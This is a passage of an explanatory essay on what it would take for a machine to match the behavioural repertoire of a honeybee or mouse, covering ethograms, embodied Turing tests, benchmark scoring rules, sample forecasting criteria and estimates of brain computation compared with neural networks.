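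The arena also limited which behaviours could be recorded. Berman and colleagues kept each fly alone under a clear dome 2 millimetres high, which stopped it flying and jumping. The fly had no food, no other fly to court and nowhere suitable to lay eggs. The 122 regions therefore cover walking, grooming and similar movements on a flat surface, and a machine could reproduce all of them without being able to fly. The researchers said that further work would have to show how the sex differences they found related to natural life.

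Automatic methods can work for more than single animals in empty dishes. *Automated computer-based detection of encounter behaviours in groups of honeybees* applied them to contacts between bees, and cameras can record mice in groups or in richer enclosures. It is much harder to record the leg movements of a bee as it travels several kilometres, or of a wild mouse as it moves through a wall.

Some laboratory findings carry over to wild animals. *Copulatory behavior and nest building behavior of wild house mice (Mus musculus)* (Estep, Lanier and Dewsbury, 1975) reports 68 mating tests with 17 male and 17 female wild mice. Their basic mating pattern was the same as in domesticated mice, though they were more extreme on some measurements. Because the tests were staged, they are better evidence of the effects of domestication than of how mice behave outdoors.

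Captivity can also add behaviours. The Stanford index has an entry for bar-mouthing, in which a caged mouse repeatedly mouths or chews the bars. This belongs in an ethogram of laboratory mice but not in a list of what mice do in their natural surroundings.

### How complete is the list?

Ethologists can estimate how much they have missed without knowing what it is. A standard formula, associated in this field with Fagen and Goldman, uses the behaviours seen exactly once:

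coverage ≈ 1 − n₁/N

Here N is the number of acts observed and n₁ is the number of behaviours that appeared only once. Coverage is the probability that the next act will be a behaviour already on the list. We can see why the formula works by removing one of the N acts at random. The chance that it was the only example of its behaviour is n₁/N, and in that case it would have been new to an observer who had seen all the others. The next act should therefore be new with about the same probability.

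Suppose an observer records 10,000 acts and sees eight behaviours only once each. The estimated coverage is 1 − 8/10,000, or 99.92%. This is a percentage of acts, so it doesn't show how many kinds of behaviour are missing from the list. The missing 0.08% could consist of eight behaviours that each make up one act in 10,000, or of 80 that each make up one in 100,000.

Kershenbaum, Freeberg and Gammon, in *Estimating vocal repertoire size is like collecting coupons*, compare counting an animal's calls to completing a set of coupons when some are rarer than others. If a behaviour makes up one act in 10,000 and each act is an independent draw, an observer who records 10,000 acts still has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 acts.

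Rare acts can matter far more than common ones. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, so she does it at most once in her life, but the sting may save the colony. A mouse may groom thousands of times and escape from an owl only once, but it would die if that escape failed. A machine that reproduced 99.92% of a mouse's acts could still lack the escape that kept the mouse alive.

The formula also assumes that the next act comes from the same conditions as the previous ones. Watching 10,000 acts in a cage reveals little about what a mouse does when an owl appears, and watching another 100,000 there would hardly help. Repetition can also make coverage look better than it is. Animals act in bouts, so a mouse that scratches 20 times in a row adds 20 to N but gives the observer little new information.

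### Whose behaviour is on the list?

A list of behaviours can describe either an individual or a group, and the choice matters much more for honeybees than for mice. According to *Mblk-1 Transcription Factor Family*, a honeybee colony consists of a single queen, 10,000 to 40,000 workers and 300 to 1,500 males, called drones. Together they keep the brood at a steady temperature and move to a new home when the colony divides. A single bee only warms a few cells or joins the swarm, and the result depends on thousands of others. A list for one bee would contain "heats a cell", while a list for the colony would also contain "keeps the brood warm", which is a much harder requirement for a machine to meet.

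The other choice is whether to include one sex, caste or age, or all of them. A list for honeybee workers leaves out mating, which only queens and drones do, and a list for male mice leaves out nursing. The sexes may also perform the same behaviour differently. Berman and colleagues found that male flies often added a kick of the middle leg while grooming the left wing, and that females walked more and rested less than males.

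Age matters too, especially for bees, because workers usually switch from hive jobs to foraging after about three weeks. Cini and colleagues saw allogrooming only in bees between 3 and 15 days old, and in only 1.5% of the workers they had marked. More than half of those groomers were seen doing it just once during the study. Allogrooming belongs on a list for the species, but most workers might never do it, and an observer who watched only older foragers would probably leave it out.

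## What must a machine do to count as matching an animal's repertoire?

An ethogram lists what an animal does but sets no standard for a machine. Someone has to decide what counts as performing each behaviour, which kinds of machine are eligible, where to test them and how to combine the results. The choice of how to combine the results can by itself change a machine's score from 93% to 10%.

### The embodied Turing test

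The best-known proposal is the embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to pass for the living one. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of the original proposal, gives two main reasons for starting with animals. The first is that the basic ingredients of intelligence, such as adapting to new situations and generalising from a few observations, exist in the circuits that animals use for sensing and moving. If so, the step from matching an animal to reaching human level would be fairly small. The second, practical reason is that neuroscientists have studied rats, mice and monkeys for decades and have collected a lot of data on them.

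The first reason is the evolutionary argument behind Moravec's paradox, so Narayanan's doubts about the paradox apply here too.

The test would come in stages, with worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. Early stages would test abilities that nearly all animals share, such as moving towards food and away from threats. Later stages would add abilities such as combining sight with smell, returning to a known place and weighing a reward against a danger. The standard for each stage would come from recordings that cover much of a species' range of behaviours. Researchers would first develop controllers in simulation, using accurate models of the animal's skeleton and muscles, then adapt the successful ones to robots. Because animals evolve new skills quickly, Zador and colleagues suggested that a system that faithfully reproduced one species might be straightforward to adapt to others. They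 also wrote that no AI system was close to passing for even one species.

The proposal does not specify who judges, for how long, or how often the judge may be wrong. *React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) describes a more specific test for robots that interact with people. It builds on the older Total Turing Test, which added perception and physical action to Turing's conversation. A human judge spends one minute with a robot and decides whether a person is operating it remotely or it is running by itself. The judge already knows it is a robot, so its body does not reveal the answer. An ethologist could similarly hide the difference in appearance by showing judges only the tracked points of a mouse's nose and paws beside those of a robot.

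Judges also sometimes mistake real humans for machines. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment with written conversations in which judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and recognized actual humans only 67% of the time. A fair pass mark for an artificial mouse therefore depends on how often the same judges accept a real mouse as real.

### What the critics say

One criticism is that such tests are far too hard. French argued in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a person could pass even the ordinary Turing test, because written questions can reveal differences in body and upbringing. He concluded that nobody needs a stronger version. His argument was about humans, but it applies equally to animals. A robot could forage, nest and escape as well as any mouse and still fail because it scratched itself too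 rarely. Passing would be impressive, but forecasters need to know what the robot can do, and a failure would reveal little about that.

Neuroscientists have made nearly the opposite complaint. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, point out that two systems can behave identically while working quite differently inside. They want a model to match recordings of brain activity as well as behaviour. Their pass mark is the natural variation between animals, which they find in three steps:

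1. Choose a measure of difference, and calculate it for every pair of animals.
2. Calculate the same measure between the model and each animal.
3. Compare the two sets of numbers with a statistical test. The model passes if the test finds no reliable difference and the model is not systematically further from the animals than they are from each other.

The same procedure works for behaviour alone, for example using the share of the night that each mouse spends on each activity. But a poor experiment is easier for a machine to pass, because a statistical test often finds no reliable difference when the animals are few or the measurements are noisy. A machine that performs far better than the animal also fails, because it is easy to identify.

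The repertoire criterion concerns only what a machine does, so it does not require matching the animal's brain activity. Such a match matters more to anyone who hopes to scale up an artificial mouse mind into a human one.

Karpathy told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he would rather build useful things than animals. That is a reason not to aim for an artificial mouse, but it doesn't make the question of whether one exists any less clear.

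### Movements or results

Some of the remaining choices are easier to see in a test that researchers have actually run. Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues (2023), in *Barkour*, modelled an obstacle course for four-legged robots on dog agility competitions. The course fits in a square five metres on a side. The robot leaves a table, weaves between poles, climbs over a steep A-shaped ramp, jumps a board half a metre long and finishes on another table. Its score is

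score = 1 − 0.1 × (obstacles failed or skipped) − 0.01 × (full seconds over 10.64)

Two small dogs scored 1.00 in about nine seconds once they knew the course. The robot averaged 0.77 and took about 25 seconds.

Barkour scores robots on results, so a robot may trot or bound as long as it clears the board. The embodied Turing test also requires the animal's movements, which are what most ethogram entries describe. Someone studying how a mouse controls its paws needs a machine that moves like a mouse. But requiring the same movements excludes any machine with wheels or propellers, however well it gathers food, so results are the better standard for a claim about ability.

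A rule that judges a machine by its results needs careful wording. If the machine only has to bring pollen to the hive, a cart that collects it by shaking a bush over a tray would pass. The definition could require pollen from several kinds of flower, with the flowers left undamaged. Signals are harder to score because their result occurs in another animal. A waggle dance works if other bees then fly to the right place. If the audience is made up of robots, their designers can have them exchange coordinates by radio, so the robots could find the place without using the dance.

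### Bodies and controllers

The Barkour robot weighed 11.5 kilograms, while the two dogs weighed 3.2 and 4 kilograms. The robot was too wide for the gaps between the last few poles and had to turn sideways, so it took more than nine seconds on a section that dogs finish in under four.

A test could let the machine have any body, since making small motors and batteries is a separate problem from intelligence, and a forecaster may care only about intelligence. But much of what small animals do depends on being small, which is a reason to require an animal-sized body. A mouse escapes through a gap that a cat can't enter, and a bee has to land on a petal. Designers could enlarge the surroundings to suit a larger robot, but that would be a different test, because heavier machines fall harder. A workable compromise is to limit the machine's weight to some multiple of the animal's.

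Barkour also allowed separate controllers for separate skills. The researchers trained one each for walking, climbing and jumping, and wrote a program that switched between them at points they had marked on the course. They then trained a single network to imitate all three. It scored slightly lower, at 0.73, but nobody had to specify which obstacle it was facing. When they trained one network on everything by trial and error, it managed the poles but could not climb the ramp or make the jump.

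The machine should be allowed specialised parts, since the bee's own brain has them. Marshall and Barron (2024), in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, describe separate regions for sight, smell and memory, and others that help a bee steer by the pattern of polarised light in the sky. A more useful rule than banning such parts would be to require that the machine itself select which behaviour to use. If a person makes that selection, or marks the course in advance, the machine has not done the part that The Transmitter considered hardest. Using a different robot for each job should not count either, because a single worker bee does most of her species' jobs during her life.

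There is more disagreement about whether the computer must be on the robot. The Barkour robot took its commands from a workstation beside the course, and a motion-capture system in the room tracked its position. Marshall and Barron object to such arrangements. A bee does everything with a brain of just over a cubic millimetre, while the reduced versions of one large language model that they discuss need roughly 20 to 100 gigabytes of memory. (Marshall is affiliated with Opteran, which develops robot navigation inspired by insect brains, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison.) The argument for remote computing is that a controller's abilities do not depend on where it runs, and computers tend to shrink. The rule for outside sensors should be stricter, because a foraging animal has to work out for itself where it is.

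### Energy and training

If the machine must be small and carry its own computer, a separate energy limit adds little, because a small robot can carry only a small battery. Without those rules, a machine can use far more energy than an animal. Zador and colleagues say that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. That would power a brain for about 5,700 years. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since it counts the energy used to train the model but not the energy that went into evolving the brain.

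Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, argued that researchers can compare how animals and machines learn only if both have the same experiences and face the same tasks. They used data from chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived in chambers where the only object was a shape on a screen, rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. They raised simulated agents in a virtual copy of the chamber. All the chicks imprinted on the shape, meaning they preferred to stay near it, but only 37% of the agents did. When the shape appeared from new angles, 87% of the chicks recognised it, compared with 5% of the agents. The agents had very simple visual networks, so the result is only weak evidence about the best systems of the time.

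A machine limited to one bee's lifetime of experience would lack what the bee inherited. Marshall and Barron note that bees can fly without practice and can navigate well after twenty minutes of flights around the hive. Karpathy gave the similar example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of being born, and said that evolution had built this ability in. In his reply to Karpathy, Patel argued that DNA is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must supply more a method of learning than a store of knowledge.

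A test could avoid that argument by letting developers train a machine for as long as they liked beforehand, provided that its experience of the test site was about as short as the animal's. This would measure how quickly the machine adapts to a new place, which is probably what most people mean when they say that animals learn fast.

### A fixed course or open ground

A fixed course lets different laboratories compare their robots. Caluwaerts and colleagues built theirs partly because an earlier set of 13 agility measures lacked a standard environment. They also worried that, with 13 measures, researchers would improve only the scores they liked and ignore the rest. Their course fits in an ordinary robotics laboratory, so a team can repeat a run hundreds of times.

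The repertoire criterion requires the machine to act in the real world, and an animal's usual surroundings have no marked course, so a claim to have matched an animal has to be tested on open ground. Examiners cannot exactly reproduce the wet leaves, gusts of wind and other animals found there, and two equally able robots may get different scores in different weather. Testing living animals at the same place on the same days would help, since bad weather would then lower the scores of both robots and animals. A fixed course is useful for engineers who want to know whether this month's controller is better than last month's.

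### Feeding, repair and reproduction

Most of an animal's behaviour serves to keep it alive or produce young, so a test that excludes such behaviour may exclude most of the ethogram. Zador and colleagues wrote that no machine could build a nest, forage for berries or care for young. But a test need not include digestion or wound healing, which an observer would not list as behaviours.

Separating an animal's behaviour from its body chemistry helps define a match. A machine could count as foraging if it searched unfamiliar ground for energy it can use while weighing the risk of staying out. Driving to a charger in a known place would not be enough, since Grey Walter's robot tortoises did that around 1950. A machine could count as caring for young if it gathered scattered pups and kept them warm, even if it made no milk. Manufacturing a copy of itself would have little to do with how mice behave,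 though it would be an extraordinary achievement.

The argument for including the whole repertoire is that its parts depend on one another. A mouse that never gets hungry, for example, has no reason to look for food where it might meet an owl. A long test without human help preserves some of this dependence, because a robot that wastes its energy or damages a leg will do worse on its other tasks.

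### Adding up the results

Suppose a machine attempts 20 behaviours. It succeeds 95% of the time on 16 of them and 10% of the time on the other four, which together make up 2% of the animal's acts. Four reasonable rules give very different scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (16 × 95% + 4 × 10%) / 20 | 78% |
| Share passed, with a pass mark of 90% | 16 / 20 | 80% |
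| Worst score | Lowest of the 20 | 10% |
| Average weighted by frequency | 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 10% | about 93% |

The plain average is useful for tracking a laboratory's progress because any improvement raises it. However, it doesn't show how performance varies between behaviours, since a machine that managed every behaviour 78% of the time would get the same score. The share passed suits a forecasting question because it gives a clear answer once someone has set the pass mark. But it doesn't count improvements that fall short of that mark, so raising the four weak behaviours from 10% to 85% would leave the score unchanged.

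Weighting by frequency measures how much of an ordinary day the machine could get through. Of the rules here, it gives the machine the highest score, but it is also the most likely to hide a serious failure at a rare behaviour. For example, if one of the four behaviours is escaping from an owl, the machine would survive only one attack in ten.

A machine's worst score is the measure closest to the repertoire criterion, which a machine fails if it lacks any behaviour. It is also the most easily distorted, because one badly worded definition can make a good machine fail, and the lowest of 20 scores will often be low partly by chance unless each behaviour is tested many times. A practical version would require a high score on nearly all behaviours and a lower minimum on the rest.

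Barkour shows how an average score can hide a weakness. The robot averaged 0.77, succeeding every time at the poles and the ramp but making the jump in only 38% of trials. A robot that ran as fast as the dogs and skipped the jump would score 0.90.

A flat pass mark can also be too high for the animal itself. The bees that sorted pictures in a maze were right about 60% of the time, so they would fail a test with a 90% pass mark. Dividing the machine's success rate by the animal's avoids this problem. A machine that was right 54% of the time on the bees' task would be 90% as good as a bee, although the examiner should first subtract the 25% expected by chance from both rates.

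### Building for the test

Once a list of behaviours is public, developers can tailor their machines to it without cheating. The Barkour researchers made about 3,600 attempts at the course while developing the test and their controllers, and a robot that has practised that much on one arrangement of obstacles may do badly on another. They partly checked this by rearranging the course. The single network climbed the ramp from the opposite end and made the jump in a new place, but this was a demonstration, not a scored test.

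The usual remedy is for examiners to publish the full list of behaviours but test only a random selection, or to keep some behaviours off the list until the test. A small selection can miss the behaviours a machine lacks. If a machine lacks four of 20 behaviours and examiners test five at random, there is a 28% chance that they test none of the four. Testing ten reduces this to about 4%.

Keeping the test sites secret is probably more useful than keeping the tested behaviours secret, because anyone can guess most of the behaviours from an ethogram. A developer who knows that the machine will have to find flowers still cannot prepare it for a particular hillside without knowing which one it is. Each site can be used only once for a given developer, and outsiders cannot check a secret test, so the examiners should publish everything afterwards.

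### Specimen resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. The two sets below only illustrate how the choices might fit together, and their numbers are arbitrary. Each question resolves "yes" if a machine meets every clause before 1 January 2031.

**Insect (a honeybee worker)**

1. The machine weighs no more than 10 grams, about 100 times as much as a bee. Several may take part if they share one design and the same software.
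2. Each machine carries its own sensors and computer. Nobody controls it, and it receives no outside signals except from other machines inside the hive.
3. An independent panel of entomologists publishes a list of 20 behaviours a year in advance. The list covers foraging, navigation, nest building, grooming, escape, care of young, signalling and learning.
4. A behaviour counts if the machine achieves the result in the panel's definition, by any movement.
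5. The test lasts 14 days at each of two outdoor sites that the developers have not seen, with flowers up to a kilometre from the hive. The machines get one hour of flight at each site before scoring begins.
6. The machines may recharge at the hive. Nobody repairs or adjusts them during the test.
7. The panel tests living bees at the same sites on the same days. The machines reach at least 90% of the bees' success rate on 18 behaviours and at least half of it on the other two.

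**Mouse (an adult house mouse)**

1. The machine weighs no more than 200 grams, about ten times as much as a mouse, and fits through a gap 4 centimetres wide.
2. It carries its own sensors and computer, and nobody controls it.
3. An independent panel of ethologists chooses 40 behaviours, drawn from both sexes, and keeps ten of them secret until the test.
4. The machine spends 30 days in an unfamiliar outdoor enclosure with soil, cover and rain. It gets its energy by finding charged batteries that the panel hides in new places each night.
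5. The panel stages attacks with a model predator at times it does not announce.
6. The machine gathers scattered model pups into a nest and keeps them warm. It need not give birth or make milk.
7. In a maze it has never seen, it learns the way to a goal in no more than twice as many tries as a typical mouse.
8. It reaches at least 90% of the success rate of mice in the same enclosure on 36 behaviours, including escape, and at least half of it on the other four.

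The machine in the scoring example would fail the insect test because it did well on only 16 of the 20 behaviours. Its developers might reply that the panel had chosen the wrong behaviours, and this choice would probably cause the most argument. If a panel divided nesting into eight actions, as the Stanford ethogram does, nesting would make up a fifth of the mouse test, and grooming might count for very little.

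The panel would then define the results. Nurse bees feed larvae with food from their own glands, so a panel that used living larvae would have to decide whether to supply this food and whether each larva must survive to adulthood. The hidden batteries have no smell and don't ripen, so developers could complain that the panel had made foraging harder than it is for a mouse, or critics that it was easier.

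Comparison with living animals is less objective than it looks, because someone has to measure how often a bee escapes from a spider, and the answer may rest on a few dozen attempts. The bee's learning flights could also cause trouble, since a machine might record every landmark in its hour and never need to learn the way a bee does. Weight and dates are arbitrary but easy to check. A 12-gram machine that met every other requirement would fail, but nobody would dispute its weight.

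Both questions also resolve "no" if nobody runs the test. A trial with an expert panel, living animals and weeks outdoors would be expensive, and a company with a capable robot might see no reason to pay for it. Letting the panel decide from published videos and reports would reduce this risk, but the panel would then rely more on impressions, which made the earlier claims about insects hard to assess.

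## How do machines compare with bees and mice on single tasks?

On the few tasks that researchers have given to both animals and machines, the machines often eventually reach a higher success rate, but they usually need far more practice, and most can do only the task they trained for. Some researchers also compare how much computation the animal and the machine use, which requires an estimate of the computation in the animal's brain.

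### How much computing power does a brain need?

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes, which affect other neurons at connections called synapses. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to imitate this signalling. The unit is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a computer performs each second, and one such operation is a FLOP. The main part of the estimate is

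FLOP/s = (synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

The synapse part covers the effect of each arriving spike on the receiving neuron, and the neuron part covers what determines whether a neuron fires.

Carlsmith allowed 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, and 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike simply adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage. The higher figures allow for complications, such as effects that build up and fade over several milliseconds. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so these ranges give a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guessed that learning and other kinds of signalling would not add much.

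These firing rates are at least a hundred times lower than the 100 signals a second that Bostrom assumed, mainly because firing uses so much energy. Carlsmith cites an estimate that if every neuron averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings often show higher rates, but they may miss large numbers of nearly silent cells.

Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy (the foundation that published Carlsmith's report), applied the formula to honeybees in a 2021 study that guicost posted on the online forum LessWrong. A bee has a million neurons and about a billion synapses. With mid-range values of 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike, the synapses need 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. The neurons, at 10,000 FLOP/s each, need another 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

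The synapse count is the least certain number for a mouse. If mouse neurons have 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, as Carlsmith assumes for human neurons, then 70 million neurons have 70 billion to 700 billion synapses. The central estimate below uses 3,000 synapses per neuron and, for the other inputs, the same mid-range values as for the bee.

| Animal | Low (FLOP/s) | Central (FLOP/s) | High (FLOP/s) |
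|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Mouse | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

Both central figures fall between those based on Moravec's and Bostrom's rates. Shor was unsure whether numbers for human neurons apply to bees, and noted that small animals tend to see faster changes than large ones, so their neurons may fire more often.

Single chips passed the central compute estimates for bee and mouse brains years ago. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the V100, a graphics chip that then cost about $10,000. By those estimates, that is enough compute for thousands of bees or about 75 mice. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which many data centres were using in 2026, reach roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the modest precision that neural networks need, more than ten times the high estimate for a mouse.

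A chip also needs enough memory, which Carlsmith assumes it has. Storing one byte per synapse would take a gigabyte for a bee's brain and about 200 gigabytes for a mouse's, not counting the record of which neurons connect to which. One researcher who simulated a human-sized brain couldn't store all its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the connections at every time step.

Estimates could be much higher if neurons must be imitated in more detail. Some researchers have found that closely imitating a single neuron from a mammal's cortex takes a neural network with several layers. Carlsmith says this could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for a human brain, or about 10¹⁰ per neuron. At that rate a bee would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is more than a Blackwell chip provides. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is probably lower, and a bee's neurons may be simpler than a mammal's.

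Carlsmith compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. The count shows that a certain number is enough, but a better design might need fewer, and the count doesn't tell you how to build the bridge. Similarly, a Blackwell chip may have enough computing power to match a mouse brain, but nobody has written a program that would make it do so.

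### Shor's comparison of bees with a neural network

Shor wanted to test a claim behind Ajeya Cotra's forecast. The forecast assumed that transformative AI would need roughly as much computing power as a human brain. As evidence, Cotra said computer vision programs were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Shor's study is a much more careful comparison than the earlier claims about insect-level machines.

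The task was few-shot image classification, learning to recognise new categories of picture from a handful of examples. Shor chose it mainly because researchers had already tested both bees and machines on it. Comparisons on many other tasks would be of little use. For example, a human brain uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer to add two numbers, but this doesn't help estimate how much computing power a machine would need to do a person's job.

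Other bee experiments were less suitable. Bees sorted symmetrical patterns from asymmetrical ones with about 85% accuracy, but this task is easy for machine vision. They also learned to recognise particular human faces, though only after many viewings. Shor seriously considered a study in which bees learned to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's, but its pictures were less like those AI researchers use.

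The comparison used bees from the 2004 maze experiment, which were right about 60% of the time. By Shor's account, each bee trained for three days and made about 80 rewarded visits. During training, the correct picture was always identical to the sample. In the later tests it only belonged to the same category, and the bees still chose it about as often. They received sugar water for correct choices during these tests, so some of them may have learned from the tests themselves. The experimenters limited this learning by testing in short bouts of about two visits per bee.

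The bees scored about 60% even when matching identical pictures, which suggests that their eyesight was the problem. They had to choose from behind a transparent wall, where Shor estimated that each picture had an effective resolution of only 20 by 20 pixels.

Shor compared the bees with a small neural network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. After seeing one example from each of five categories, in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the network classified new pictures correctly 72.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%. Shor calculated that the bees' 60% accuracy with four choices was equivalent to about 55% with five. Shor had picked the network whose score was closest to the bees', and others scored up to about 90%.

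Shor then estimated how much computation each side used per picture:

- **The bee.** About a third of a bee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, a part of the brain involved in learning and vision. A third of 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s is about 4 × 10⁹. If a choice takes five seconds, it uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.
- **The network.** Shor took the known cost of a larger network, ResNet-18, and scaled it down for fewer layers and smaller pictures. This gave 2 × 10⁷ FLOP.

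The bee therefore used about 1,000 times as much computation as the network and was less accurate.

### Problems with the factor of 1,000

The five-second figure was a guess. Shor did not find a time per choice in the 2004 paper, but the paper did report about two visits per bee in a ten-minute test. With around ten bees, that allows 30 seconds per visit, including the flight through the maze. The ratio would be 200 if a choice took one second and 3,000 if it took 15 seconds.

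The share of the bee's brain used for classification is also uncertain. Shor counted all of the mushroom bodies, though they do much more than classify pictures. Carlsmith considered that classification might use between 0.3% and 10% of the human visual cortex. Applying those percentages to the mushroom bodies would cut the ratio to between 3 and 100. Shor thought bees would still be about ten times less efficient on the lowest of these estimates, because they were also less accurate. But Shor left out the optic lobes, which do most of a bee's early visual processing, so the true share could also be higher.

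The estimate of the network's compute may be too low. Shor scaled ResNet-18 by depth and image size but not by the width of its layers, and doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its compute. Shor acknowledged that working directly from the network's design would probably be more accurate. Few-shot networks of this type often have wide layers and shrink the image less sharply at the start than ResNet-18 does, so the true figure could be ten or more times higher, which alone would bring the ratio down to 100 or less.

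The comparison also counted only the computation needed to classify a picture and left out training, as one commenter objected. Training can take far more computation. In Carlsmith's example, ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. If the same ratio held for Shor's network, training it would have taken about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A bee's whole brain would perform about 5 × 10¹⁶ in a six-week life, not counting the evolution that produced it, so the two totals could be quite close.

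Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised what is probably the most important objection. The network did nothing except classify pictures, while the bee's brain had evolved for a whole range of tasks. One should expect a specialist to be more efficient than a generalist, whatever the two are made of. Shah gave three examples of what this might mean for a bee:

- She also uses her eyes to detect movement and judge depth, while the network needs only the features that help with classification.
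- She might recognise a drawing of a flower when the network, trained on photographs, could not. Another commenter recalled that bees were surprisingly bad at abstract shapes, but Shor replied that they were pretty good at them.
- She may know the right answer and fly somewhere else because she wants to do something different. A bee that could classify 90% of the pictures might then score only 60%.

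Shah guessed that accounting for these points would lower the ratio by a factor of about 50, from 1,000 to 20. He did not derive that factor from measurements, but a large reduction seems right.

Even without these objections, Carlsmith's ranges for the bee's brain would allow any ratio from about 17 to about 90,000, so we can't use the study to determine how much more efficient the network was. It does support the more modest conclusion that a machine can match a bee at this task with an amount of computation that a bee's brain could plausibly supply.

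Shor also applied the result to Cotra's forecast. If machines need 1,000 times less computation than brains, transformative AI might need only 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with Cotra's central figure of 10¹⁶. Entering this in her model moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor thought the evidence too uncertain for such a large change and suggested 2045. Shah also arrived at about 2045, using his ratio of 20. Even a five-year change seems too large for evidence from a few bees in a maze, since the result depends so heavily on the task and the network.

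### What few-shot systems do now

The 2019 network is now mainly of historical interest. Many newer systems start with a large model already trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. An early example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Models of this kind can often recognise a category when given only its name. People can also show a current multimodal language model a few labelled pictures and ask it to classify another. Such systems can easily tell an ordinary photograph of a flower from one of a landscape.

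The larger versions of CLIP also use far more computation, around 10¹¹ FLOP per picture, which is several times Shor's figure for the bee. Comparing the bee with one of them would have made the bee look more efficient, although these models can recognise far more categories than the small network could.

High accuracy is also weaker evidence of fast learning than it was in 2019. Shor warned that a classifier could do well on a few-shot test because it had memorised similar pictures. A model trained on a large part of the internet has almost certainly seen thousands of flowers, so it may be recognising a familiar category rather than learning a new one. To compare it fairly with a bee, researchers would need categories that neither had seen before.

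### Tests borrowed from animal psychology

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated arena in which a program looks for food while solving problems adapted from experiments on animals. Its developers ran a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, in 2019. GoodAI's *Animal olympics results* lists ten categories of test, including avoidance, spatial reasoning, numerosity (judging how many things there are) and object permanence (understanding that food still exists after it disappears behind a wall).

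Entrants were given the name and a brief description of each category, but not the tests. They could try their programs on 300 representative problems and saw only a score for each category. This made it harder to build a program for one particular puzzle.

Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later compared 30 of the competition's programs with children aged six to ten. The programs and the children did about equally well on simple navigation, and both did badly at using tools. The children were much better at making detours and at finding food that had gone out of sight. In 2024, researchers connected large language models to the arena. The models completed some of the tests but did worse than children. Newer models might do considerably better.

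These results are hard to use for judging which animals a program matches. The tests resemble ones that animals have taken, but crows and mice have not taken these versions, and a six-year-old child is a much higher standard than a mouse. A program that failed a detour test might still handle detours better than some animals.

### Learning a labyrinth

Mice and machines have taken more directly comparable tests in mazes. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that mice learned a "10-bit choice" after ten rewards. That is as hard as getting ten left-or-right decisions correct, which means picking one of 1,024 equally likely options. Many mice improved abruptly from one minute to the next, as if they had suddenly understood the layout.

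Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, built virtual versions of the labyrinth for people and programs. The mice had explored in complete darkness, so the people could see only one and a half tiles ahead. In an hour, 17 people collected an average of 16.4 rewards and ten mice collected 18.6. About 30% of each group improved suddenly. Some people followed the walls, as they had learned to do in other mazes, and this slowed them down.

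The researchers tested a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard program that learns by trial and error from rewards, in the same maze. They also tested o1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, which received its surroundings as text. At each step, the input to both programs showed only whether there was a wall, a reward or an empty space in front of them, behind them and on either side, and neither program collected any rewards.

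Guimarães and colleagues then gave the programs their coordinates and the direction they were facing, which a mouse can estimate by keeping track of its movements. The DQN now learned the best route, but only after 100,000 steps. The language model collected a few rewards in 600 steps, fewer than an average mouse or person in a similar time. The experiment had to stop there because the record of previous steps had become too long for the model to process. Those 600 steps took about seven hours and cost $15.

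The DQN's failure without coordinates is not very surprising, because a basic DQN has no lasting memory of where it has been and can't distinguish two junctions that look the same. A program with a memory or a built-in map would be a better comparison, and Guimarães and colleagues say that existing algorithms could easily solve their maze by exploiting its grid. The language model dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

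The DQN's 100,000 steps took about a minute on a single graphics chip, while the mice needed an hour, so the program was much faster by the clock. But it needed far more experience than they did, even allowing for the several steps it could take to walk down one corridor. Experience matters more for a robot, because a robot in a real burrow can't run through 100,000 steps in a minute.

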